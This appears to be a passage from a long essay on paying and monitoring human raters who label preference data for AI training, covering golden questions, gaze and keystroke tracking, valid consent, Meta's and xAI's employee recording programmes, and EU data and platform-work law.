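Economists usually use a principal-agent model to analyse pay for work that the employer can't observe. The principal (here the AI company) offers a contract, and the agent (the rater) then chooses how much effort to put in. Effort is unpleasant or takes time, so a rater who earns the same regardless of effort has a reason to put in less.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, apply this to preference data. They assume that a rater judges a share η of the items carefully and clicks at random on the rest. The company wants to estimate η from the clicks. It could have an expert judge some of the same items, but careful people also disagree about preferences, so a mismatch with the expert doesn't prove that the rater was careless. On three of the four datasets they examined, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked items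 per rater to distinguish good work from bad. If a rater judges 1,000 items a week, a weekly check would require the expert to repeat roughly 10% to 50% of the work, which might remove much of the reason for hiring the rater.

Their alternative is to show the rater some items twice. If a careful rater contradicts themselves 5% of the time, the chance that the two answers match is

0.5 + 0.45η.

A rater who is always careful will give the same answer on 95% of the repeated items, one who is careful 80% of the time on 86%, and one who always clicks at random on 50%. The method doesn't require anyone to decide which answer is right, but it does assume that careless clicks are random. A rater who always picks the longer answer, or asks the same chatbot each time, will be very consistent without being careful.

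Golden questions are hidden items with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a bonus for raters who do well on them. Suppose there are two golden questions, each with two possible answers, and raters who get both right receive a bonus worth half the base payment. A careful rater who gets each one right 95% of the time has a 90% chance of earning the bonus, while someone clicking at random has a 25% chance. The careful rater's expected bonus is therefore higher by about a third of the base payment. Careful work is worthwhile for raters who would accept less than that for the extra effort of being careful on every item.

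Raters who can tell which questions are golden can pass the check by working carefully on those alone. Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore say that golden questions should look like the others and have answers that hardly anyone would dispute. They also recommend using between a few tens and a hundred of them, because raters can game a system that has too few.

Goodhart's law applies again when the pass mark is fixed. As the company checks more items, it estimates the rater's effort more precisely, so a rater who is comfortably above the mark can safely do less. Checking more items still brings the company closer to what it would get if it could observe effort directly, but only slowly. According to the formulas in both papers, going from 10 checked items to 1,000 shrinks this shortfall about 17-fold with a pass-or-fail bonus, but would shrink it about 100-fold if pay rose steadily with the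 share of checks passed.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested golden questions on 90 Prolific workers, who judged which of two answers was safer. Each worker judged nine pairs, including two checks. For half the workers, the checks were ordinary-looking pairs on which a reward model was almost certain of the correct choice. For the others, the same pairs contained an instruction, such as one to select Response 2.

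| Type of check | Accuracy of workers who passed both | Accuracy of those who failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden golden question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Visible instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Hidden questions separated careful workers from careless ones somewhat better. All 90 workers had the same bonus offer, so the experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful. It also used safety questions with fairly clear answers. If a reward model is used to choose the golden questions, a rater may lose the bonus for sincerely disagreeing with that model.

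### Why a pause has no golden answer

A golden question needs an answer that nearly every careful person would give. There is no such answer for how long someone should look at a paragraph about wool. In the drift-diffusion model, even one rater with a fixed preference and a fixed decision boundary takes a different amount of time on each attempt. Showing the item twice doesn't solve this, because the rater will already know the text and read it faster the second time.

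A vendor could compare each rater's gaze or timing with the average. But this would penalise people who read unusually, including some with disabilities, and give everyone a reason to imitate the average reader. That imitation would shrink the differences between people that the developer wanted to record.

The vendor could check whether a rater has read a passage by, for example, hiding a sentence recommending bleach halfway through answer B and later asking whether the answer contained anything dangerous. A correct reply suggests that the rater read that part, but it does not show whether the time they spent on the rest reflected interest, confusion or a wish to look busy.

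### More sensors

A vendor that suspects faking can add another sensor. Cursor tracking reveals when someone has just left the page open, and a webcam when someone is nudging the mouse while looking at a phone. Several signals are harder to fake than one because the rater has to keep them consistent. On long answers, where cursor and gaze normally move together, a cursor that moved down the page while the eyes stayed at the top would look suspicious.

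Each addition also records more of the rater's life. A webcam captures the rater's face and perhaps a child in the background, whereas a timer stores only a number. Electrodes would be a lot to ask of someone earning $15 an hour. Honest raters face the same intrusions as dishonest ones.

False alarms also harm honest raters. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed Zhang and colleagues' tests, a rate that was not statistically distinguishable from the 2.4% among people tested in person. If honest people on Prolific fail as often as the people tested in person, about two in five of the flagged respondents are innocent. A vendor that suspends raters on this evidence takes away their income, whereas a survey researcher who discards their answers does little harm.

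Better detection may still be worthwhile where faking is common and the sensor is unintrusive, as with keystroke timing on Mechanical Turk. Using a webcam to catch faking is harder to justify when nobody would fake the signal if it didn't affect their pay.

### Keeping pay independent of the signal

A simpler remedy would be to make neither pay nor access to work depend on pauses, gaze or cursor movements. Raters would then probably have little financial reason to fake them. The vendor can instead attach bonuses to the stated judgements, which it can check with golden questions and repeated items. A few raters might still want to influence the model, for political reasons for example, and could click quickly to make their opinions count for more.

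However, a rater's motive depends on what they believe about the vendor as well as on what the contract says. A rater on the median wage and hours in the American survey earns $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, so a four-week suspension would cost them $1,740. If they think there is a 1% chance that looking idle will get them suspended for that long, the expected loss is $17.40, more than an hour's pay. Nudging the mouse takes almost no effort, so they will probably do it even if the vendor has promised not to look.

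Raters have reason for such doubts, since many in the same survey had been suspended or found the rules unclear. If a vendor already uses mouse movements to catch idle workers, it can't expect raters to ignore this when it starts collecting the same movements as training data.

For raters to believe that the vendor won't punish them, it would have to give up the ability to do so. It could send the traces to a separate organisation that doesn't know the raters' names, and ban disciplinary use in a contract that a union or a court can enforce. The vendor would then need another way to catch raters who paste in a chatbot's answers, because it could no longer use their keystrokes against them.

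## What valid consent from a rater would require

Valid consent is permission given with adequate information, understanding and freedom to refuse or withdraw. It can make acceptable what would otherwise wrong a person, such as tracking their eyes through a webcam. Adequate information includes what the vendor measures, but a vendor that wants natural behaviour from its raters has a reason to say little about this, because raters can only fake a signal they know about.

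Most of the conditions come from research ethics. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 at the end of a trial of Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent essential and allowed subjects to end an experiment. The Belmont Report of 1979, on which American research rules still rest, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Ethics boards usually also expect researchers to state the study's purpose and let people withdraw later.

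Suppose a vendor wants to record the rater with the stained rug. The conditions would come to something like this:

| Condition | Response time | Gaze | Keystrokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A timer runs, and the time affects how much the click counts | Software estimates where the rater looks, and either does or doesn't store video | The log includes typing rhythm and deleted words |
| Understanding | A fast click may count as a strong preference | A long look may count as approval | Rhythm can identify a person and may hint at illness |
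| Voluntariness | The same task and pay without a stored time | The same task and pay with the camera off | The same task and pay without the log |
| Specific purpose | Training a reward model, not setting time limits | Training, not checking attention | Training, not catching people who paste text |
| Withdrawal | The vendor deletes the times and keeps the clicks | The vendor deletes the gaze data | The vendor deletes the log and keeps the final comment |

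Clicking "I agree" can fall well short of valid consent. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two senses of consent, a person's own informed authorisation and whatever satisfies an institution's rules. A vendor can therefore have a signed form from every rater without having most raters' informed authorisation.

Taking the time to understand what they are consenting to also costs raters money. A 2,000-word privacy notice takes eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and someone who could be earning $15 an hour would make $2 in that time. A vendor that wants raters to read the notice should keep it short and pay them for the time they spend reading it.

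### Coercion, undue inducement and exploitation

Critics of how vendors get raters' agreement often call it coercion. Sometimes they are right, but they use the word for complaints that need different remedies.

Coercion works through a threat. If a vendor owes a rater $200 for finished work and withholds it until they switch on a webcam, the vendor is threatening to keep the rater's money. It is harder to say whether a vendor makes a threat when it stops offering work without a webcam. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Coercion* (1987) that a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves a person worse off than they have a right to be. On that view, the answer depends on whether the rater has a claim to continued work. An employee with a contract may have one, but a freelancer who was never promised any hours has probably received a harsh offer rather than a threat.

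An undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it impairs someone's judgement. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel has argued that this is a problem only if the money leads people to accept a serious risk that a reasonable person would refuse. A large bonus for permanent rights to use a rater's face might meet that condition, but an extra dollar an hour for cursor tracking doesn't. Most raters earn too little for excessive pay to be a realistic concern.

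Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, and it can happen even when both sides gain and nobody is deceived. A vendor might pay raters 5 cents more per item for gaze data and sell the data for a dollar. The raters may fully understand the deal and prefer it to no deal. Their consent could then be valid, but they would still have a complaint about the price.

Raising pay answers the complaint that raters are paid too little, but it doesn't help with coercion. An ethics board worried about undue inducement might even ask for lower pay. For low-paid raters that would usually be a mistake, because they would still be recorded and would be paid less for it.

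Many raters badly need the money, and philosophers disagree about how this affects consent. Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice isn't voluntary if the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. The usual objection is that a patient whose only alternative to surgery is death can still validly consent to it. But the surgeon didn't cause the disease and can't cure it without operating, whereas a vendor could easily offer the same task with the recording off. A fair practical test of voluntariness is therefore whether raters can refuse the recording without losing the task or any pay. A vendor can meet this test without relieving raters' poverty, but it can't use that poverty to obtain data the job doesn't need.

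### What raters cannot know or hold back

When raters type "B is padded", they know what they are telling the vendor and can leave the comment out or soften it. They have no such control over a pause. They may not notice it, and they can't know what it reveals, because that depends on what else the vendor has recorded and on methods that may not exist yet.

Raters can't withhold their response times while working. They can cover a webcam and limit what a keystroke log captures by typing as little as possible, but every click produces a response time, measured from when the answers appear. Changing how long they pause only changes the time recorded. Raters therefore have no real way to refuse unless the vendor provides one by not storing the time.

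A rater who agrees to share their gaze so that a chatbot can learn which answer they liked may also be handing over evidence of a disability. In *Detecting Readers with Dyslexia Using Machine Learning with Eye Tracking Measures* (2015), Luz Rello and Miguel Ballesteros recorded the eye movements of 97 people as they read, 48 of whom had dyslexia. Their classifier identified who had it with about 80% accuracy. Typing can also reveal a health condition. In *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease* (2016), Luca Giancardo and colleagues used only how long people held down each key. Given one person with early Parkinson's and one without, their method would pick out the one with the disease 81% of the time. Neither study involved raters, and a cheap webcam would do worse than Rello and Ballesteros's laboratory equipment.

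Wrong guesses about raters' health can hurt them too. Suppose a keystroke test catches 75% of people with early Parkinson's and wrongly flags 25% of everyone else. If 5 of a vendor's 1,000 raters have the disease, the test flags about 4 of them, along with 249 people who don't have it. If the vendor gave less work to everyone flagged without telling them why, most of the people it penalised would not have the disease.

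A vendor can act on signs of illness or disability without looking for them. A rater with dyslexia may spend longer on both answers, and a method that treats slowness as indifference would then give their judgements less weight. Fatigue also distorts response times, and the log of someone who rates until midnight would record that they were working while exhausted, which they might not want a future employer to know.

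### The comparison with medical tests

People often consent to things whose results they can't foresee. A patient who gives a blood sample doesn't know what the laboratory will find, and may learn of a disease they had never heard of. We still consider their consent valid, so it seems unfair to hold a company that times raters' clicks to a stricter standard.

The reply is right about foresight, but a patient knows, at least roughly, which question the doctor is asking. The doctor asks it for the patient's benefit, tells the patient the answer and must keep it confidential. The test also takes only a minute, while a rater's log grows all day. The results go to someone who decides whether the rater gets more work, and the rater may never see them. A closer comparison would be a blood sample that an employer requires, keeps and can analyse again whenever a new test becomes available. Most people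 would want to know which tests the employer planned to run.

Biobanks store tissue for studies that nobody has designed yet, and many ask donors for broad consent, in which the donor agrees to a kind of research and to a committee that vets each new use. A vendor could partly address the same problem for raters by promising to use traces only to estimate preferences, never to infer anything about health or to judge performance, and by letting an outside body check that it keeps the promise. Raters would then know what the vendor may try to learn from their data, even though they couldn't predict what it would find.

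Raters' consent doesn't protect people who never agreed. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum (2014) point out in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* that what a few people disclose can allow the same thing to be inferred about everyone else. A classifier fitted to the cursor movements and stated choices of 59 willing workers could later be run on the cursor logs of people who were never asked.

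### The disclosure dilemma

The conflict between consent and an honest signal can be set out as an argument:

1. Consent is valid only if raters know what the developer measures.
2. Raters who know this, and have a stake in the result, change their behaviour.
3. Changed behaviour no longer shows what they prefer.
4. So a developer can have valid consent or a valid signal, but not both.

The first premise is true, but it leaves open how much raters need to know. Compare three notices that the rater with the rug might read:

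| Notice | Enough for consent? | Use to someone gaming the measure |
|---|---|---|
| "We collect usage data to improve our services" | No | None |
| "We record how long you take and where your pointer goes, and use this to estimate how much you like each answer" | Probably | Some |
| "Scrolling to the end of an answer raises its score, and a click within 15 seconds counts three times" | Yes, with detail to spare | A great deal |

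The middle notice gives raters enough information to decide whether to consent, and lets them object if they don't want anyone drawing conclusions from their pauses. They don't need the exact weights to decide, just as people sitting an exam are entitled to know the subject but not the questions. This avoids the worst of the conflict for a developer, although a rater could still guess from the notice that lingering over an answer counts in its favour.

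The second premise depends on the words "have a stake". The listeners in the previous section changed their behaviour when they knew what the music player learned from, and their stake was that they cared what it would play next. Raters mostly care about their pay and their access to work. If neither depends on the trace, most of them have little reason to game it. People may also act differently simply because somebody is watching, for instance by reading more dutifully than usual. This isn't gaming, but it would affect the data, and paying raters differently wouldn't prevent it.

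The third premise is too strong as stated. In the previous section's examples, a rater who added the same delay to every item did not change the order of the times, and heavy faking weakened the signal without erasing it. A change in behaviour can even help. Chang and colleagues asked their workers to point the mouse at what they were reading, which probably made the cursor a better guide to their attention.

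The IFLLM dataset is the best available test of the argument. The workers knew that their eye and cursor movements were being recorded and agreed to it, and these traces still predicted their choices somewhat better than the text alone did. So people who know about the tracking don't necessarily stop revealing what they like.

The test is less decisive than it seems, though. The workers' pay didn't depend on where they looked, so they had no stake in the result. According to the paper, the consent page covered the experiment, the webcam and data security, but the paper doesn't mention telling workers that time spent on an answer would count in its favour. And since everyone was told about the recording, the test can't show how much better the traces of uninformed workers would have been. A better experiment would give half the raters the middle notice and half the detailed one, and offer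 half of each group a bonus tied to the trace. If the traces lost their value only among raters offered the bonus, the conflict would come from the pay and not from the disclosure.

On present evidence, that seems the more likely result. The dilemma is serious for a vendor that also uses the traces to decide who gets paid or suspended, but it doesn't give other developers a good excuse for secrecy.

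### Telling raters later

A developer who still worries about the middle notice can postpone some details. Psychologists sometimes mislead participants about an experiment's purpose, because knowing it would spoil the result. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires them to explain the deception, preferably at the end of the session, and to let participants withdraw their data. In a milder version, researchers tell participants in advance that something is being held back, so that participants at least agree to the concealment.

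Explaining the study afterwards and letting raters delete their data suits a one-hour study better than a job. Raters who have heard the explanation will remember it next week, and they may tell their colleagues. A vendor could wait until the end of a month-long project, but by then it would have a month of recordings from people who might have refused. The right to delete is also of little use if training has already begun, so the explanation has to come before the developer uses the data.

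Deletion can change who is represented in the data. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters have a disability that shows up in their gaze. After the explanation, 40 of them delete their data, as do 95 of the other 950. The group's share of the raters falls from 5% to about 1.2%, and the reward model learns less from people whose needs developers may already overlook. These raters should still have the choice, but the developer can soften the effect by deleting only their gaze traces and keeping their clicks, if they agree. This works if the developer uses the traces to weight the clicks, which can then be given an ordinary weight. If the traces have replaced the clicks in training, deleting the traces leaves no training data from these raters.

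The previous section proposed separating pay from the traces to protect against faking. This also makes consent more voluntary, because raters who can't lose money by pausing have less to fear from a timer or from asking the vendor to switch it off. Of the available measures, this one helps most with both consent and the quality of the signal.

### How IFLLM obtained consent

Chang and colleagues recruited their workers under a protocol approved by their university's institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks research on people before it starts. A new worker first saw a page that asked for consent and mentioned the webcam. The browser then asked separately for permission to use the camera. The researchers stored estimated gaze positions but no video, and anonymised the workers' Amazon IDs before releasing the data.

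The calibration page also helped workers understand gaze tracking, though the researchers used it for a technical reason. A red dot showed where the software estimated the worker was looking. Watching a dot follow one's eyes down the screen probably explains gaze tracking better than a paragraph of legal text. The researchers turned the dot off for the main task because it would have distracted workers.

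The system also recorded less obvious behaviour, such as when a worker looked away from the screen. One of the classifier's inputs was the share of time that the worker's head stayed inside the green box. That share could fall because the worker was tired, had a tremor or was interrupted by a child. A worker who agreed to eye-tracking might not have expected anyone to use their head position to guess which chatbot they liked.

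Leaving early could also cost workers money. They received the password for claiming their payment only at the end of a task, after three pages of questions, and the paper doesn't mention partial payment for anyone who stopped halfway. Someone who felt uneasy about the camera after ten minutes could close the page, but would apparently lose the pay for those ten minutes. Paying people for the time they spent before stopping would fix this cheaply.

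Even so, the study by Chang and colleagues came much closer to valid consent than anything known about commercial rating. The workers chose the task from many on Mechanical Turk, nobody's main job depended on it, and they knew that a camera was on. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. Their website's code is public, which would make such tracking easier to build.

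### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that software on their work computers would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots, to train AI agents. Staff could help just by doing their daily work, according to a memo seen by Reuters and cited in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026). The tool, the Model Capability Initiative, ran on a list of approved apps and websites. Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content and wouldn't use the data for any other purpose.

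When Meta employees asked whether they could opt out, Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Gmail was on the approved list, and Bosworth suggested that people with concerns avoid checking personal email at work. When someone asked what kind of privacy review the project had gone through, he answered "the usual kind?" Staff in Europe were exempt because Meta couldn't run the tool under European privacy and labour laws.

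Meta disclosed a lot by the standards of the rating industry. Employees knew the programme's name, roughly what it recorded and what it was for. But valid consent must also be voluntary, and employees could refuse only by leaving their jobs. Platformer reports that Meta confirmed 8,000 layoffs the same week. Meta's approach was closer to not asking for consent than to obtaining it badly.

An employer's authority is a fair defence of security software, but a weaker defence of Meta's decision to record employees without asking. Employers own the laptops and decide how people use them, and taking a job means accepting reasonable instructions, including some monitoring. But these employees took their jobs before the programme existed, and the recordings were meant to build agents that might one day do those jobs. Meta couldn't appeal to the disclosure dilemma either, because it wanted examples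 of how people use menus and shortcuts, and employees who knew about the recording had no obvious reason to use a menu differently. Volunteers would have supplied much the same kind of data, but less of it.

Meta then made concessions in stages. In early June it let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and described by Toohey (2026) in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. By then more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request for a permanent exemption. A pause can keep a password or a medical form out of the log, but it is nearly useless as a way to refuse recording, because an employee would need sixteen consecutive pauses to cover an eight-hour day, even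 if Meta allowed them.

On 22 June Meta suspended the programme after it emerged that anyone in the company could read sensitive data from it. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) lists private conversations, performance data and transcriptions among the exposed material. A Meta spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* said there was no sign that employees had accessed it improperly. The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* reports Bosworth's later explanation that a researcher had moved the data to the wrong place and that nobody outside had broken in. An accident like this doesn't retroactively cancel anyone's consent, but it shows that a rater who accepts a consent page's assurance that the data is secure is trusting the company's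 own staff to handle it properly, as well as trusting the company to keep outsiders out.

A lawsuit has since raised the question of purpose. In July, 26 employees sued Meta over the layoffs, claiming that it used keystroke and activity data, among other things, to decide whom to dismiss (CBS News, *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs targeting employees on medical*). They say this harmed people on medical or family leave, who couldn't build up activity scores while away, and people whose disabilities reduced their output. Meta maintains that people make such decisions (Tilo, 2026, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*). At a hearing, the judge indicated that he would not immediately block most of the dismissals, but would look more closely at those of four people on work visas (Law360, *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted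 Cuts*).

It is unclear whether any of that data came from the Model Capability Initiative, which Meta had announced only weeks before the layoffs began. If it did, Meta broke its promise about how it would use the data. Even if it didn't, the case shows why such promises are hard to rely on, because the same kind of record can be used to train an agent or to rank employees, and employees can't tell how theirs is being used.

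In mid-September the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme resumed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta hadn't said whether it had already trained any models on the recordings. No restart had been reported by early December. Making the programme optional would be a large improvement, provided managers don't learn who declined.

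Meta's employees won these changes because they could organise, talk to reporters and, in many cases, find other work. A freelancer who doesn't know the customer's name can do little of this.

### xAI's recordings of faces

In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI asked more than 200 employees to let it film their faces as they talked to colleagues, according to internal documents that Business Insider obtained. Tangermann reports in *Grok's New Face* that the project, called Skippy, was meant to train the chatbot Grok on their facial expressions. One employee asked whether their face could be used to say something they had never said.

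xAI used a consent form, and people there seem to have had more opportunity to refuse than at Meta, at least at first. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a company lawyer told staff they would need to provide biometric data to train xAI's animated companions. When people must sign a form to keep doing their job, their signature shows that they were informed more than that they agreed.

The form also gave xAI "permanent" access to the data, including images of the employees, according to the Ukrainian outlet Українська правда. A lead engineer told staff the footage would help Grok "get a face", and the project manager said the company would later use it to create human avatars. An engineer assured people that their faces would never appear in a product. An employee who relied on that assurance and signed the form agreed to much more than they had in mind. When a spoken promise is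 narrower than the signed licence, the company should rewrite the licence to match the promise.

Permanent access also rules out withdrawal, which is worse for a face than for most data because a person can't replace their face as they could a leaked password. Facial expressions are partly involuntary, so a person filmed in conversation for an hour reveals boredom, irritation or unease that they would have kept out of a written answer.

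### Whether raters are workers or research subjects

Raters often get neither an ethics review nor a right to withdraw without penalty, because the company or researcher regards them as workers. A volunteer who did the same task in a university study of attention would get both.

Under the Common Rule, the main American research rules, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, by interacting with them or from identifiable private records. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Divyansh Kaushik, Zachary Lipton and Alex John London, 2022) argues that the important word in this definition is "about". If a rater clicks A and a researcher records that A is the better answer to a question about rugs, the information is about the answers, and the rater is more like a laboratory assistant reading a thermometer. The same click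 becomes information about the rater if the researcher uses it to study how people of different ages judge advice. The paper therefore rejects blanket rulings that raters are, or are not, human subjects.

They also describe a loophole in which one team collects data from crowdworkers without studying them, and another later studies the workers using a copy of the data without names. It's possible that neither team counts as doing research on human subjects, although a single team that did both would. In a similar case, Facebook and Cornell University researchers published an experiment in 2014 that had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether moods spread. Cornell's ethics board had decided it didn't need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment itself. A vendor that logs keystrokes to catch cheats, removes the names and sells the logs to an AI developer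 would fit the same pattern.

*Beyond Fair Pay* (Boaz Shmueli, Jan Fell, Soumya Ray and Lun-Wei Ku, 2021) argues that the drafters of the legal definition of a human subject didn't foresee crowdwork, and that labelling tasks can harm people whether or not they meet that definition. A task may expose workers to disturbing text, for example, or collect sensitive information about them. The paper recommends that researchers assess these risks using the principles of the Belmont Report, and notes that few language technology papers that use crowdworkers mention an ethics review.

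The case against treating all raters as research subjects is that review takes time and would often achieve nothing. Someone who marks whether a photograph contains a bus faces no more risk than any other office worker. That person's protection comes from a decent wage and a contract, and calling them a research subject might even help a company argue that they aren't an employee.

Recording raters' implicit behaviour makes them research subjects, because a record of where someone looked ten times a second is information about that person on any ordinary reading. Even a developer interested only in the answers has to study the rater before the behavioural data is useful. Adjusting for hurried raters, as described in the section on pay per item, means estimating each person's decision boundary, which measures how cautious they are. Chang and colleagues sorted their workers' gaze into reading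 styles, including one for people who barely read the answer. They treated these workers as research subjects, which was correct by Kaushik, Lipton and London's test.

The label "research subject" has limited legal force outside universities. The Common Rule mainly covers research with federal funding, and a company can say that it is improving a product rather than seeking general knowledge. A company can still follow the same standards voluntarily. A rater can also be both a worker and a subject, who is paid for the rating and has a separate right to refuse to be recorded.

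### Withdrawing after the model is trained

By the time a rater changes their mind, the gaze log from one evening may be in the vendor's files and in a dataset that other people have downloaded, and it may have slightly influenced a reward model and a chatbot trained with that model. Deleting the vendor's copy doesn't remove the downloaded copies or the log's influence on the models.

The surest way to remove someone's influence from a model is to retrain it without their data. This is feasible for a project the size of IFLLM, because its busiest workers each did only about 3% of the tasks on average and a random forest trains quickly. For a large chatbot, retraining at one person's request would be far too expensive. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), propose dividing the training data into parts, training a model on each and combining their outputs. With 20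 parts, a deletion means retraining on only a twentieth of the data. But retraining the reward model this way doesn't remove the person's influence from a chatbot that has already been trained to score well on the old one.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a participant withdraws, and American guidance lets them keep the data they have already collected. They have good reason to, since dropping the data of everyone who left a drug trial could hide the drug's side effects. A chatbot developer can't give a safety reason for keeping a record of one rater's pauses. It can better argue that one rater among thousands has almost no effect on the finished model, and that nobody could easily recover that rater's pauses from it.

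How much that matters depends on why the rater wants to withdraw. If they are worried about exposure, deleting the original logs removes most of the risk, because a colleague could read those logs or a future employer could analyse them. Meta's accident involved stored records, not a trained model. Deleting the logs does very little for a rater who objects to helping build a system that may replace them.

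A developer could hold new traces for, say, 30 days before using them, and delete them if the rater asks during that time. If the rater asks later, it could leave the traces out of any future model. Before recording starts, it should tell raters plainly that it can't remove their influence from models it has already released. Raters who can't accept that should be able to rate with the recording off.

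## What the law forbids even when a rater agrees

Suppose a vendor in Italy meets every condition in the previous section. It tells the rater with the stained rug what the webcam measures and offers the same task with the camera off, and the rater sincerely agrees to be recorded. If the vendor's software then infers from the rater's face that answer B annoyed them, the vendor has probably still broken the law. In the European Union, some uses of workers' data are illegal even when the worker agrees to them.

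### Why agreement may count for little

The usual justification is that the vendor controls the rater's income, so a rater's consent is weak evidence of what they wanted if refusing would have lost them work. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), gives this reason in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains the law. It states that people who work through platforms often can't refuse consent without harming their position, so platforms should not rely on that consent to process their personal data.

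The objection is that such rules also stop people who would gladly sell. A rater who doesn't mind a webcam loses the extra dollar an hour someone would have paid for it, and the lawmakers who made the rule don't need the money. Poor people have few things to sell, and removing one seems an odd way to help them. The argument that raters agree under financial pressure may also rule out too much, because the same rater took the job for the money and nobody concludes that they should not be allowed to work.

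The reply is that vendors can't easily limit the offer to willing raters. Suppose 20 cents an hour would compensate 70 of 100 raters for the webcam, while the other 30 would need $3. The vendor offers 50 cents. If raters can refuse without penalty, the 70 accept and gain 30 cents an hour each, or $21 in total. If the vendor makes the webcam a condition of the job, all 100 may accept, and the 30 would then lose $2.50 an hour each, leaving the group $54 an hour worse off overall.

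On these figures, a ban is better than compulsory recording but worse than a real choice. The case for a ban therefore depends on whether a regulator can tell a real choice from compulsion. This is hard when software hands out the tasks, because a rater who refuses the webcam and then gets no tasks can't tell whether work is slow or they are being punished. A ban makes most sense for data that could do raters serious harm and that developers can manage without, such as facial expressions. It is harder to justify for response times.

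### Consent and its alternatives under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, including a response time stored next to a worker's ID. A company needs one of six legal grounds to process such data. Consent is one, but it must be freely given, and according to a recital, a company should not rely on it where there is a clear imbalance between the company and the person.

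The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers employees' consent problematic in most cases but doesn't rule it out. Its 2020 guidelines accept consent in an example where an employer asks staff for permission to let a film crew record in their part of the office, and gives anyone who refuses an equivalent desk elsewhere. The equivalent for a rater who refuses to be recorded would be the same task at the same pay without the recording.

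A vendor that can't use consent will probably turn to legitimate interests. It must have a lawful aim, such as building a better chatbot, and need the data for that aim. The rater's interests must also not outweigh the vendor's. The Board accepted in December 2024 that AI developers can in principle rely on this ground for training models.

Necessity is the difficult requirement to meet for implicit behaviour, because the vendor already has the rater's click. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, webcam gaze added almost nothing to the cursor data, so a vendor would struggle to argue that it needs the webcam. Response times are much less intrusive to collect, but there is also little evidence that they reveal anything about preferences between long answers.

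A company that relies on legitimate interests must also stop processing a rater's data if the rater objects, unless it has compelling reasons to continue. This may give raters more real choice than a consent form they have to sign to get the job. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to state expressly that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests, and to make the right to object unconditional when they do.

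Whichever legal ground a company uses, the GDPR limits it to purposes compatible with the one it collected the data for. Compatibility depends partly on how closely the purposes are related, what people could reasonably expect and how the new use could affect them. A vendor would probably fail this test if it logged keystrokes to catch cheats and later sold them as evidence of preferences, or if it recorded raters' pauses to train a model and then used them to decide whom to suspend.

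Health data has stronger protection. A vendor that used gaze to identify raters with dyslexia could not rely on legitimate interests alone and would need explicit consent or another narrow exception. Explicit consent again raises the problem of unequal power. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

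The directive goes further for people who find work through a digital labour platform, which is a business that organises people's paid work at a customer's request, at least partly online, and uses automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. Websites that only advertise jobs are excluded. A recital mentions crowdwork sites as businesses that may qualify. Outlier appears to fit, since it gives freelancers tasks for AI companies and tracks them with software.

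The directive reserves the term "platform worker" for someone who has an employment contract or whose working conditions amount to employment. Its data rules cover anyone who does platform work in the EU, including the many raters who are officially freelancers, wherever the platform has its headquarters. EU countries must also give people hired through an agency or subcontractor the same protection.

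Article 7 forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. They also may not use personal data to infer that state, a disability, an illness or union membership, among other things. These limits apply from the start of recruitment, and the article contains no exception for consent. So a platform could not use raters' keystrokes to test them for Parkinson's disease, even if they all volunteered.

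The definition includes systems that monitor "activities carried out within the work environment", and a cursor log does that even if the developer uses it only for training. Arguing that such a log isn't monitoring would therefore be a weak defence.

A better defence is that Article 7 binds platforms and not their customers. Chang and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk but recorded them on their own website, so the researchers were more like a customer than a platform. An AI company that hosted its own rating page could make the same argument. It would still be bound by the GDPR and the AI Act, but it might escape the strictest of the three laws by moving the recording script from the platform's website to its own.

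The directive also limits how much a platform can withhold to keep the signal honest. Platforms must tell workers what they monitor, how and why, and who receives the data, which is close to the middle notice in the previous section. If an automated system also influences pay or access to work, the platform must disclose its main parameters and their relative importance. That is closer to the detailed notice, which makes gaming easiest. A platform can therefore keep more of its method private if it doesn't use the traces in decisions about its workers.

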